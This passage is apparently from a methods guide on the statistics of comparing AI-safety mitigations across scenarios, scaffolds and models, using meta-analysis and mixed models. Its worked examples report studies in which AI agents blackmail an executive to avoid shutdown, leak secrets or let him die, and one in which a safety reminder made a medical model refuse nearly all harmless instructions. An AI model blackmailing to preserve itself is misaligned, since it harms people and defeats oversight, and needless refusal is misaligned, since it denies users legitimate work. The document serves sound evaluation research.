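Repeats may matter for comparing mitigations even when a high ICC suggests that they add almost nothing to the estimated rate in one condition. The comparison uses differences between conditions, and after pairing by scenario, most of the remaining variance in those differences may be run-to-run variance.

Wang found this pattern when comparing language models on maths and programming tests. Run-to-run variation was usually larger than the variation from question to question in the true difference between two models, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% typically need to differ by about 8 points for a significant result if the analysis uses pairing alone. Averaging over many answers to each question as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. In a comparison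 of two training runs on software repairs, averaging results from five successive versions of each model raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

It is unclear whether mitigation effects behave the same way, since all of Wang's data measure correct answers. The effect of a prompt that makes an agent slightly more careful everywhere might. But a check that blocks harmful emails and not harmful database commands would have a very uneven effect across scenarios, and repeating the same scenarios would do little to reduce the resulting uncertainty.

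Adding a scenario reduces the variance at least as much as adding a repeat, even when most of the variation is between runs. The reason to run more repeats is that new scenarios cost money to write and check. If a new scenario costs as much as *c* trials, the best number of repeats per condition for one model and one mitigation is √(σ²*c*/ω²). With the variances from the invented experiment and *c* = 40, this is about 10.

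In the full experiment, every scenario is run on 10 models under 3 conditions, so each extra repeat takes 30 trials. The best number of repeats then falls to √(2σ²*c*/(30ω²)), or between 2 and 3. A hundred repeats would be best only if adding one scenario took as many resources as running 62,500 trials, which is more than the whole experiment.

The exact number of runs per problem isn't critical. In Zhou and colleagues' data, five runs were best if a new problem cost about as much as 73 to 88 answers. Using five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the best design if problems actually cost ten times as much as that, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much.

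However, a team with only one trial per scenario and condition can't decide whether its next trials should be repeats or new scenarios, because it can't tell whether repeats would agree. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs of every task agreed, one run per task would give the same score for a fifth of the price, but an evaluator with only one run per task could not know that they agreed. The team can still calculate a valid standard error for new scenarios from the spread of the differences.

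The number of repeats can also differ between scenarios, since agents' results vary much more from run to run on some tasks than on others. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the share of configurations that finished in some runs but not in others ranged from 18% on one task to 72% on another. When only a fixed set of scenarios matters, Neyman allocation gives each scenario a number of repeats in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes.

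For example, an agent might do harm in 50% of trials in each of 8 scenarios and 2% in each of the other 12. Neyman allocation would assign about 176 repeats to each of the 8 and 49 to each of the 12, instead of 100 to every scenario. This lowers the variance of the average rate by 28% without extra trials. The team must average the 20 scenarios' rates with equal weights, because pooling the trials would give more weight to the scenarios with more repeats.

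The true standard deviations are unknown, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) first runs a small pilot on every task and then allocates the remaining runs. The pilot results can stay in the final estimate without biasing it, as long as the evaluators fix each stage's weight in advance. A team measuring harm should also set a minimum number of repeats for every scenario, since five safe trials in a pilot are weak evidence that a scenario is always safe.

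### When a variant counts as a new scenario

Writing 200 scenarios takes a lot of work, so a team may write 20 and ask a language model to turn each into ten variants. A variant may change only superficial details, such as a client's name or the date of a complaint, or it may change the tools, the temptation and the person who would be harmed. Superficial variants are probably little better than repeats, because a mitigation that works in one will usually work in the others.

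The amount of information that variants add depends on ρ, the correlation between the true mitigation effects in two variants of the same scenario. *F* original scenarios with *V* variants each carry as much information as *FV*/(1 + (*V* − 1)ρ) independent scenarios. With 20 originals, ten variants of each and a correlation of 0.8, the 200 variants are equivalent to only 24 independent scenarios. With 10 repeats of each variant, the standard error is 5.2 points, only slightly below the 5.7 points without variants. If the correlation is 0.2, the variants are equivalent to 71 independent scenarios and the standard error is 3.2 points. A pilot with several variants of each original can estimate the correlation.

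Even very similar variants are usually a better use of trials than exact repeats. Ten repeats of each of ten variants use as many trials as 100 repeats of the original, and they also average out any quirks of the original's wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this kind of choice on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The best plan was to add new questions first and, when those ran out, new wordings of the prompt. Repeating every call three times was 1.6 to 2.4 times as error-prone for the same budget.

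What counts as a scenario also depends on the claim the team wants to make. If a company's agent only answers complaints about software faults, a varied set of such complaints is a sample of what it will face, and each one can count as a scenario. If the claim is about office work in general, the complaints together are closer to a single scenario, and the analysis should treat them as one group, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* did with tasks from the same template.

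### Why more tasks stop helping

Adding scenarios can't remove uncertainty about the scaffold. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, is the standard way to study several sources of variation at once. It splits the variance in scores into parts due to the objects being ranked, the conditions of measurement and the interactions between them. Researchers can then calculate how reliable a ranking would be with more of any condition, such as scenarios or scaffolds.

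Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. For each of nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they calculated how reliably it ranks the underlying models. With *n*_T tasks and *n*_A scaffolds, the reliability is

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_TM²/*n*_T + σ_MA²/*n*_A + σ_e²/(*n*_T*n*_A))

Here σ_M² is the variance from differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. The term σ_TM² measures how much a model's advantage depends on the task, σ_MA² measures how much it depends on the scaffold, and σ_e² is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means the observed ranking would hold for all similar tasks and scaffolds. A task that is equally hard for every model, or a scaffold that helps every model equally, doesn't affect the ranking, so the formula has no term for it.

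As the number of tasks grows, the two terms divided by *n*_T shrink to zero, but the scaffold term stays. The reliability can therefore never exceed

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/*n*_A)

These are the results for five of the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability | With unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
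| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

The gain of 0.097 for τ-bench Airline, a customer-service test, is the largest of the nine.

On GAIA, adding a second scaffold would improve reliability much more than adding tasks. On average, Hardy and colleagues attribute 4.2% of the variance to lasting differences between models, 10.2% to the interaction of model and task, 7.9% to the interaction of model and scaffold, and 26.7% to the remainder. With one scaffold and 165 tasks, these shares give a reliability of 0.34, close to the published 0.32. A second scaffold would raise it to 0.51 by halving the error from the interaction of model and scaffold. Unlimited tasks would add less than 0.01, because averaging over 165 tasks already reduces the other two error terms to almost nothing.

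These estimates are rough. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, often a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark, which is too few to measure scaffold variance well. For Online-Mind2Web, the study's estimate of the agreement between the rankings that two scaffolds produce was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The results also depend on which models were ranked, since any test looks less reliable when the models perform almost equally well.

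Using a wider variety of tasks improved projected reliability more than adding similar ones. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised it from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running the full set of benchmarks cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

### Scaffolds in a mitigation comparison

The reasoning about limits carries over from rankings to mitigation effects, but the numbers don't, because they come from tests of task completion. In a ranking, a scaffold causes error if it favours some models over others. In a mitigation comparison, a scaffold that raises the harm rate equally in both conditions cancels out, and the error comes from scaffolds in which the mitigation works better or worse. If the effect varies between scaffolds with a variance of ω_A², the team has to add ω_A²/*A* to the variance of the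 average effect, where *A* is the number of scaffolds. No number of scenarios or repeats will reduce this term. (A smaller term, for effects that depend on the particular combination of scenario and scaffold, shrinks as the number of combinations grows.)

If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between scaffolds, the design with 200 scenarios, 10 repeats and one scaffold has a standard error of 10.2 points for scaffolds in general, not 2.2. Running each scenario twice on each of five scaffolds takes the same number of trials and lowers the standard error to 5.0 points.

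There is some direct evidence that scaffolds affect safety. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models questions from four safety benchmarks, either directly or through one of three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 responses. One scaffold added a critic, a second call to the same model that checked each answer for safety and accuracy, as a mitigation might. The critic lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the effect ranged from a 7.6-point drop on questions about social bias to a 4.1-point rise on questions about common misconceptions.

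Another scaffold, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered them separately and combined the answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points on average. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user's opinions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Much of the average loss probably occurred because the parts usually no longer contained the multiple-choice options, so the scaffold changed the test as well as the agent. These tests used single questions rather than long agent trials, but an agent scaffold that shortens or rewrites its inputs could remove a safety instruction in the same way.

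Gringras also calculated that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, against 15.1% for the benchmark. The scaffold still matters, because most of the variance (77.6%) was between individual responses and largely averages out over the roughly 2,500 responses in each cell, while the scaffold's effect does not. For example, DeepSeek V3.2's score on the misconception questions differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst set-ups.

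The reliability of a combined safety score for ranking the models was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is wide partly because the calculation used only five models. Even with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, the projected reliability was 0.51.

A team also can't say anything precise about scaffolds in general after testing only a few. If it treats scaffolds as the independent units, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate with two scaffolds, and 2.8 with five. Testing two scaffolds can still show that a mitigation fails in one of them, which may be the most useful thing to know.

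A company that will deploy its agent in only one scaffold doesn't need to sample others. It should run every trial in that scaffold and limit its claim to it. In the data of Hardy and colleagues, rankings of model-scaffold combinations had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, because differences between scaffolds counted as part of what the test was measuring.

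## How mitigation effects differ between models

A mitigation can work well on one model and do almost nothing for another, even in the same scenario and scaffold. Models also differ in how often they do harm without any mitigation (their baseline rate). These baseline differences cause few problems in a mitigation comparison, because the team compares each model's behavior with and without the mitigation. Differences in the mitigation's effect matter more, because they limit what the team can conclude about models it hasn't tested.

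### One safety instruction on many models

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* tested small and medium-sized models as AI agents with access to a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the agent down and was having an affair, so the agent could blackmail him. In one condition, the system prompt included an instruction not to jeopardise human safety. With 100 trials per condition, this instruction lowered the blackmail rate from 28% to 15% for Gemma 3 12B, from 18% to 8% for Ministral 8B and from 3% to 1% for Llama 3.1 70B.

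*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* has too little data to support its conclusion that the instruction works equally well at any scale. The instruction cut the rate roughly in half each time, but the 95% interval for the relative reduction runs from 6% to 69% for Gemma and from 3% to 80% for Ministral, so the true effects in the two models could be very different.

A sequel in May 2026 showed that they do differ. It covered 22 models from nine developers, up to five versions of the system prompt and three scenarios (blackmail, leaking secrets and letting an executive die). Each condition again had 100 trials, with GPT-4o as the judge. There were about 7,000 trials in total, because most models did not go through every combination. These are the blackmail rates for six models that blackmailed often without the instruction:

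| Model | No instruction | Safety instruction | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% | −85 (−92 to −78) |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% | −82 (−90 to −74) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% | −35 (−45 to −25) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% | −21 (−31 to −11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% | −14 (−21 to −7) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% | +2 (−10 to +14) |

A model's baseline rate is a poor guide to how much this instruction will help. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 have almost the same baseline rate, but the instruction lowered the rate by 85 points in one and 21 in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 12B have very different baselines (99% and 28%), but their rates fell by nearly the same amount, 14 and 13 points.

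Different baselines may still account for some of the variation in percentage points. For example, an odds ratio of 0.2 lowers a 50% baseline by 33 points but a 95% baseline by only 16. But baselines can't explain the gap between V4 Flash and V3.2, because theirs are only one point apart.

The sequel describes DeepSeek Chat, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as resistant to instructions. The falls for V3.2 and Gemini are small compared with GPT-4.1's, but they are about four times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek Chat's result is less clear because its interval includes both a fall of 10 points, which would prevent about one blackmail in seven, and a rise of 14 points. Its data rule out a large benefit in this scenario, but not a modest benefit or some harm.

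They are also weak evidence of how DeepSeek Chat behaves in other scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro looks fairly resistant to the instruction in the blackmail scenario, where its blackmail rate fell by 35 points, but the same instruction lowered its rate of leaking secrets from 54% to 12% and its rate of letting the executive die from 91% to between 10% and 13%. A team that tests one scenario can't tell whether a mitigation works poorly on a model in general or only in that scenario.

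### The average effect and the spread around it

A mitigation may work better on some models than on others, just as a drug may work better in some medical trials than in others. Statisticians usually combine the results of such trials with random-effects meta-analysis, which applies directly here if each model is treated as a trial.

Let *θ_m* be the true effect of the mitigation on model *m*. The analysis assumes these effects come from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ (tau). The random-effects mean, μ, is the average effect over models of this kind. The between-model standard deviation, τ, measures how much the effect varies from one model to another. If τ is 0, the mitigation has the same effect on every model.

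If each estimate of *θ_m* has a standard error *s*, the estimates have a variance of τ² + *s*². To estimate τ, the team has to subtract *s*², the part due to chance, as with the spread between scenarios.

For the six models above, the average effect is a fall of 39 points and the standard deviation of the observed effects is 36 points. The standard errors from 100 trials per condition are only 4 to 6 points. Subtracting their average variance gives 36.4² − 4.7² = 1,300, so τ is about 36 points. Almost none of the variation is due to chance within the trials, so running 10,000 trials per condition would have left it nearly unchanged.

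How precisely the team knows the average depends on what the average is meant to describe. For these six models in this scenario, it is a fall of 39 points with an interval from 35 to 43. If the six stand for a wider population of similar models, the standard error is 36.4/√6, or about 15 points, and the interval runs from 1 to 77. (With only six models, the multiplier is 2.57.)

Suppose mitigation A's effect in the invented experiment has a τ of 20 points. With *k* models, the standard error of the random-effects mean is √((τ² + *s*²)/*k*). Each model has 2,000 trials per condition, so *s* is about 1.2 points if the 20 scenarios are fixed. With 10 models, the standard error is 6.3 points. Measuring each model's effect perfectly would reduce *s* to 0, but the standard error would still be 6.3 points. The average effect for just the 10 tested models has a standard error of 0.4 points.

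### Predicting the effect on another model

A company that wants to use a model that wasn't tested needs to know how much a mitigation's effect varies between models, as well as its average. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares two sets of medical data. One has eight real trials with no measurable differences between their effects, and the other has 80 invented studies whose effects vary widely. The two sets have the same average effect, and they also have the same standard error because the larger number of studies in the second makes up for their variation. A reader who saw only those two figures would not know that the effects in the second set vary so much.

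They therefore proposed a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true effect in a new study, or here on a new model:

estimated μ ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean. The multiplier *t* comes from the *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom and is larger than 1.96 to allow for the uncertainty in τ. For 10 models, *t* is 2.31. If τ is 20 and SE is 6.3, the interval extends 2.31 × √(400 + 40), or about 48 points, on either side of the mean.

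If the average effect is a fall of 30 points, its confidence interval runs from a fall of 16 to a fall of 44. The prediction interval for a new model runs from a fall of 78 points to a rise of 18, so the team can be confident that mitigation A helps on average but can't promise that it will help the next model. If the effects follow a normal distribution with exactly this mean and τ, the mitigation would make about one model in 15 worse.

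Testing more models narrows the two intervals at very different speeds. These are the distances from the mean to either end of each interval, in points, when τ is 20:

| Models | Interval for the average | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 70 |
| 10 | 14 | 48 |
| 20 | 9 | 43 |
| 40 | 6 | 41 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 39 |

Adding models beyond the first 10 or 20 hardly narrows the prediction interval, because most of its width reflects real differences between models. To predict more precisely, the team would have to find out why the effect varies, for example by checking whether it is larger in newer models.

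### How far to trust a prediction interval

Prediction intervals depend on less secure assumptions than ordinary confidence intervals. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains that the formula requires normally distributed effects and the *t* multiplier is an ad hoc correction. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, also find no convincing theoretical basis for using *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. They note that one popular program uses the normal distribution by default. In the example, this would give 41 points on either side instead of 48.

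A 95% prediction interval is supposed to contain 95% of the true effects only on average, over many repetitions of the whole analysis. Mátrai and colleagues ran simulations with 3 to 100 studies and found that, when there were few studies, most intervals contained nearly all the true effects but some contained much less than 95%. A team that publishes one interval from 10 models therefore shouldn't say that 95% of future models will fall inside it, even if those models resemble the tested ones.

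τ is hard to estimate. If the effects on 10 models have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 points. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends also publishing a confidence interval for τ, because the prediction interval doesn't show this uncertainty.

The method is harder to apply to the six models in the blackmail scenario. Their prediction interval runs from a fall of 147 percentage points to a rise of 69, although a rate can't change by more than 100 points. It is also doubtful that the effects are normally distributed, since two are above 80 points and the other four are 35 or less. Using log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, avoids impossible values, but the interval is still wide. For a new model that blackmails in 95% of trials without the instruction, the predicted rate with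 it ranges from under 1% to over 99%. This width is reasonable because six such different results provide little information about another model.

Higgins and colleagues also note that, whatever the shape of the distribution, at least 95% of true effects must lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. With a τ of 20, that is 89 points on either side, so assuming normality accounts for much of the apparent precision.

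### Mitigations with more even effects

A τ of 36 points comes from one instruction in one scenario, and the effects of other mitigations vary less between models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. The models received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving a patient someone else's medication, and a judge model assessed whether their responses violated medical ethics.

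The researchers then tried the Self-Reminder mitigation on the 17 models that had violated the rules in more than 80% of cases. It asks the model to be a responsible AI, first in the system prompt and again after the user's instruction. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. The rate fell for 15 of the models, by up to 13.0 percentage points, and rose for the other two, by 3.3 and 0.7 points.

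Self-Reminder's effects ranged over 16 points among 17 models, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With 270 instructions, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 3 points, so τ, the standard deviation of the true effects between models, is probably around 3 or 4 points. The rise of 3.3 points amounts to only nine instructions and could be due to chance. Self-Reminder seems consistently weak on these models, whereas the safety instruction in the blackmail scenario was very strong on some models and weak on others.

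However, the 17 models were the least safe of the 72. Nakao and Takemoto plausibly suggest that prompts have little effect on models with weak safety training, but they did not test the reminder on the other 55 models. Their estimate of the average effect, and any estimate of τ based on it, applies only to models that already obey most harmful instructions.

A mitigation's side effects can vary between models much more than its benefits do. On a matching set of harmless instructions, most models refused about as often with the reminder as without it. But medgemma-4b-it, a small medical model, refused 7.0% of the instructions without the reminder and 96.3% with it, which would make the robot useless. A hospital could not learn this from an average over 17 models, so teams should publish each model's refusal rate as well as its harm rate.

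In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally tested whether mitigation effects differed between models. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take a particular action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ only in one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe, such as whether company policy allows the upload. They define an agent's sensitivity as how much more often it takes the action when the action is safe than when the action is unsafe.

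They then changed two features of the request. Checkpoint framing told the agent that its answer was only a recorded decision, with nothing executed and no further turn. Restricting the choices meant that the agent could only take the proposed action or stop, and could not do something else instead. These are the average changes in sensitivity, in percentage points:

| Model | Checkpoint framing | Restricted choices |
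|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +13.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | +10.9 | −4.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | +16.4 | −6.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | +29.3 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +11.1 | +20.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +8.4 | −0.4 |

Chen and colleagues used a Wald test to check whether the effects really differed between the six models. The test compares the spread of the estimates with the spread expected by chance, given their standard errors. If all six models had the same true effect, the test statistic would average about 5. It was 107 for the framing and 381 for the restricted choices. Both results remained highly significant when the researchers allowed for similarities between situations built from the same template.

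Such a test shows that the effects differ but not by how much. Higgins and colleagues recommend estimating the size of the variation rather than testing whether effects are equal, which they rarely are. Based on the published intervals, the standard deviation of the effects between models (τ) is about 7 points for the checkpoint framing and 10 points for the restricted choices.

The framing raised sensitivity in all six models, while restricting the choices clearly raised it in some and clearly lowered it in others. The average of +4.3 points for restricted choices is therefore almost useless as a guide to any one model. Even the framing could lower sensitivity in another model, since its prediction interval runs from −7 to +37 points.

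### Whether the tested models are a sample

All these calculations treat the tested models as a sample from a larger population of models. The main reason to do this is that most readers will use a model that was not in the experiment, often because it did not exist yet. An analysis that covers only the tested models gives those readers no measure of how risky it is to apply the results to their own model. Researchers already use this approach for language models. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses a random-effects estimate to summarise the effect of altering models' internal activity, because the effect varied across models, datasets and the tools used to measure it.

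A handful of models is a very small sample for estimating how much models differ. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by treating its six models as a sample from a broader population, and warns that six models give a very imprecise estimate of the variation between them. Nakao and Takemoto studied 45 open-weight models and estimated that family membership explained none of the variation in violation rates after adjusting for size and release date. However, they call this result suggestive rather than conclusive because the models came from only four families.

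Testing related models also provides less information than testing the same number of unrelated ones. In the Self-Reminder test, two of the three largest improvements were in versions of the same medical model, Llama3-Med42, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The formula used earlier for variants of a scenario applies here. If the 10 models in the invented experiment come from five developers, two from each, and the effects on models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the 10 provide about as much information as 6.7 independent models. The standard error of the average effect rises from 6.3 to 7.7 points.

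Mitigation effects can differ widely between models from the same developer. In the blackmail scenario, the effects for the four DeepSeek models were −85, −35, −21 and +2 points. Their standard deviation was 37 points, about the same as for all six models. A result for one model may therefore not hold for the developer's other models, or even for the next version of the same model.

The hardest objection is that nobody can define the population of models. Researchers choose models that are popular, affordable or interesting, and the average effect depends heavily on the choice. For the six models in the table, the average fall is 39 points. Adding the three smaller models from the first blackmail experiment reduces it to 29. Also adding the five models that almost never blackmailed in any condition (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) reduces it to 19. Each average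 is correct for the group of models it covers.

Higgins and colleagues partly answer this. They agree that the population is imaginary, in medicine as much as anywhere else, but argue that the analysis requires only exchangeability, a judgement that the effects will be similar and that nobody could say in advance which will be larger. If there are known reasons to expect a difference, such as model size, the analysis should include them and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable.

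This makes the assumption easier to check, though it will often be false. GPT-4.1 had a blackmail rate of 91%, but OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 blackmailed in 1% of trials without the safety instruction, so the instruction had almost nothing to prevent. Testing the instruction on GPT-4.1 could therefore have given a misleading idea of how useful it would be on later models. Developers try to fix the problems of old models in new ones, so it is hard to call the two exchangeable.

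A prediction interval is most reliable for models of the same generation and type as those tested. For a much newer model, the uncertainty is larger than the interval, by an amount that can't be estimated from the data.

### Reporting each model separately

The alternative is to publish a separate effect, with its own interval, for each model tested and make no claim about other models. A company choosing between the tested models needs exactly these results. In the invented experiment, each interval for the 20 scenarios would extend only about 2.4 points on either side of the estimate.

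Testing whether a mitigation works better on one model than another requires an interval for the difference between its two effects. It isn't enough that one effect is significant and the other isn't, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash's fall of 14 points and DeepSeek Chat's rise of 2 points. The difference between these effects is 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30, so the instruction probably works better on Gemini, though perhaps by very little.

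Showing that two models respond equally is harder still. A safer method than the one Luettgau and colleagues suggest is to decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, say 5 points, and check whether the whole interval for the difference lies within that range. They suggest treating two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies inside the interval for the other. This rule can't be right in general, because a model with very few trials has an interval so wide that it contains almost any other.

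### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between calculating one average effect for all models and analysing each model separately. It estimates an effect for every model but moves each estimate towards the average, with the least reliable estimates moving furthest.

The steps are easiest to follow in percentage points:

1. Estimate the effect on each model separately, with its standard error *s*.
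2. Estimate the average effect and τ from all the models, as above.
3. For each model, calculate the weight λ = *s*²/(*s*² + τ²).
4. Move the model's estimate towards the average by the fraction λ of the distance between them.

Suppose a seventh model in the blackmail scenario blackmailed in 7 of 10 trials under each condition. The estimated effect from its own data is zero, with a standard error of about 20 points. With a τ of 36, λ is 0.24, so the estimate moves about a quarter of the way towards the average fall of 39 points, to a fall of roughly 10. For DeepSeek Chat, which had 100 trials per condition, λ is only 0.03 and the estimate moves from +2 to +1. For a model in the invented experiment, with 2,000 trials per condition and a τ of 20, λ is below 0.004 and pooling barely changes the estimate.

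Pooling has more influence when the true effects are similar. If chance contributed 3 of the 4.5 points of variation in the Self-Reminder test, λ would be about 0.4, and the largest improvement, 13.0 points in Llama3-Med42-8B, would shrink to about 10. The largest of 17 noisy estimates is usually too large, partly because of chance, and partial pooling corrects for that. The adjusted estimates are better on average, but they can be worse for a model that is truly unusual. *Study specific prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* recommends publishing the adjusted estimates next to the separate ones so readers can see how much pooling changed them.

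### The mixed logistic model

In practice, software does all the steps at once and works directly with the individual trials. The usual method is a mixed logistic model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes in which some of the terms vary randomly between groups. For the comparison of mitigation A with no mitigation, a simple version is

log odds of harm = α + *a_m* + *b_s* + *x*(β + *d_m* + *e_s*)

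Here *x* is 0 without the mitigation and 1 with it. In the first part, which describes the control condition, α is the average log odds of harm, *a_m* is how much more or less dangerous model *m* is than average, and *b_s* is the same for scenario *s*. In the brackets, β is the mitigation's average effect, and *d_m* and *e_s* are how much that effect differs for model *m* and scenario *s*. In this statistical model, *a_m*, *b_s*, *d_m* and *e_s* each follow a normal distribution centred on 0. The standard deviation of *d_m* is τ, now in log odds.

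Leaving out *d_m* is a common and serious mistake. A statistical model with only *a_m* lets baseline rates differ but treats the mitigation's effect as the same for every AI model. The reanalysis in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* has this form. After allowing for differences between the six models' baselines, it reports an odds ratio of 0.17 (interval 0.12 to 0.23) for the effect of a change in conversation memory on one kind of hallucination. If the effect of memory also differs between models, that interval is too narrow for models in general. A team that analysed mitigation A this way could report a precise average from 20,000 trials per condition and miss the main source of uncertainty.

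A fuller version adds terms for each combination of model and scenario. *DEPART* (2026), which studies seven models in 54 languages on about 18 benchmarks, treats such combinations as random effects because separate estimates for hundreds of them would be unstable. It leaves out the three-way combination of model, benchmark and language because, with only one result for each, a real effect can't be separated from noise. The invented experiment repeats every scenario 100 times, so it can estimate how the mitigation effect varies across pairings of model and scenario.

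HiBayES, the framework from Luettgau and colleagues, fits models of this kind with Bayesian statistics. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each unknown quantity a probability distribution, called a prior. The software combines the priors with the data and draws thousands of possible values for every quantity, in proportion to how plausible they are. The middle 95% of the values for *d_m* gives an interval for how unusual model *m* is, and the values of τ show how uncertain the spread is. To predict the effect on a new model, the analyst draws a new *d* for each value of τ, so the prediction includes the uncertainty in τ.

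One of their examples shows how this changes an average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates the overall score at about 66%, midway between the two areas, with a much wider interval. A mitigation comparison with far more trials on cheap models than on expensive ones would need the same correction.

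Another example, closer to a mitigation comparison, estimates how reasoning effort affects success on GAIA, the test of general-assistant tasks, using 11,650 trials on four models. The effect could differ by model and difficulty level. More effort helped o3-mini at all three levels but o1 only at the lower two. However, the published equations give each effect its own prior average, so the effects aren't pooled towards a common value. Partial pooling of mitigation effects requires a shared average, like β above.

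### When the mixed model misleads

With few models, the prior for τ can largely determine the answer. In a two-model example, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that gives a 95% chance that the standard deviation between models is below 0.2 in log odds. A difference of 0.2 would move a rate of 50% by about 5 percentage points. In the blackmail scenario, the effect of the safety instruction has a standard deviation of about 1.8 across the six models. A team that used the narrow prior for its mitigation effects would be assuming in advance that models respond almost identically. Luettgau and colleagues advise simulating data from the priors first to check whether they imply anything unreasonable. Repeating the analysis with a wider prior would also show how much the prediction for a new model changes.

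Estimation fails in a different way for models that never do harm in the trials. Claude Opus 4.7 never blackmailed, with or without the safety instruction. Its observed odds of blackmail are therefore 0 in both conditions, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the data contain no information about the odds ratio. The software still produces an estimate, based on the average of the other models. The six models in the table have an average odds ratio of about 0.05, so the software could report that the instruction cuts Claude's odds of blackmail by about 95%, even though the trials can't show a reduction from a rate that was already zero.

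With the standard prompt, at least seven of the 22 models never or almost never blackmailed. Including them distorts the estimates for the other models, because a normal distribution of baselines fits badly when some models are at 0% and others at 95% or more. It is better to list these models separately, with their rates, and to estimate β and τ from the models with harmful behavior to prevent. The average effect then applies only to models with a substantial baseline rate.

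Similar clustering occurs within a model when it always does harm in some scenarios and never in others. Luettgau and colleagues found this kind of clustering in GAIA, where most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100%. An ordinary binomial model fitted these data poorly. A beta-binomial model, which gives each group of repeats its own probability of success and allows those probabilities to cluster near 0 and 1, predicted new data better. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agent tests in general, and it would suit the invented experiment if its scenarios show the same clustering.

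Changing the assumed distribution will not help if the effects fall into separate groups for a reason that the analysis ignores. For example, some models may treat the safety instruction as a rule and others as one consideration among many. The effects would then cluster around a large fall and a small one, and the estimated average would be between them, where there are hardly any models. With six or ten models, no statistical test can detect this reliably, but a plot of each model's effect often makes it obvious.

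## Rare harmful actions and zero counts

A model that does no harm in 100 trials under mitigation A may still do harm later. If its true harm rate is 3%, 100 independent trials will include no harmful actions about 5% of the time.

If the true rate of harmful actions is *p*, the chance of *n* safe trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 2.95% for 100 trials. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

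To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful actions is below 1%, a team needs 299 trials with no harmful actions. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. If one trial is harmful, the team needs 473 trials to conclude that the rate is below 1%. In the invented experiment, if a cell has no harmful actions in 2,000 trials, the team can conclude with the same confidence that the model's average rate in those 20 scenarios is below 0.15%.

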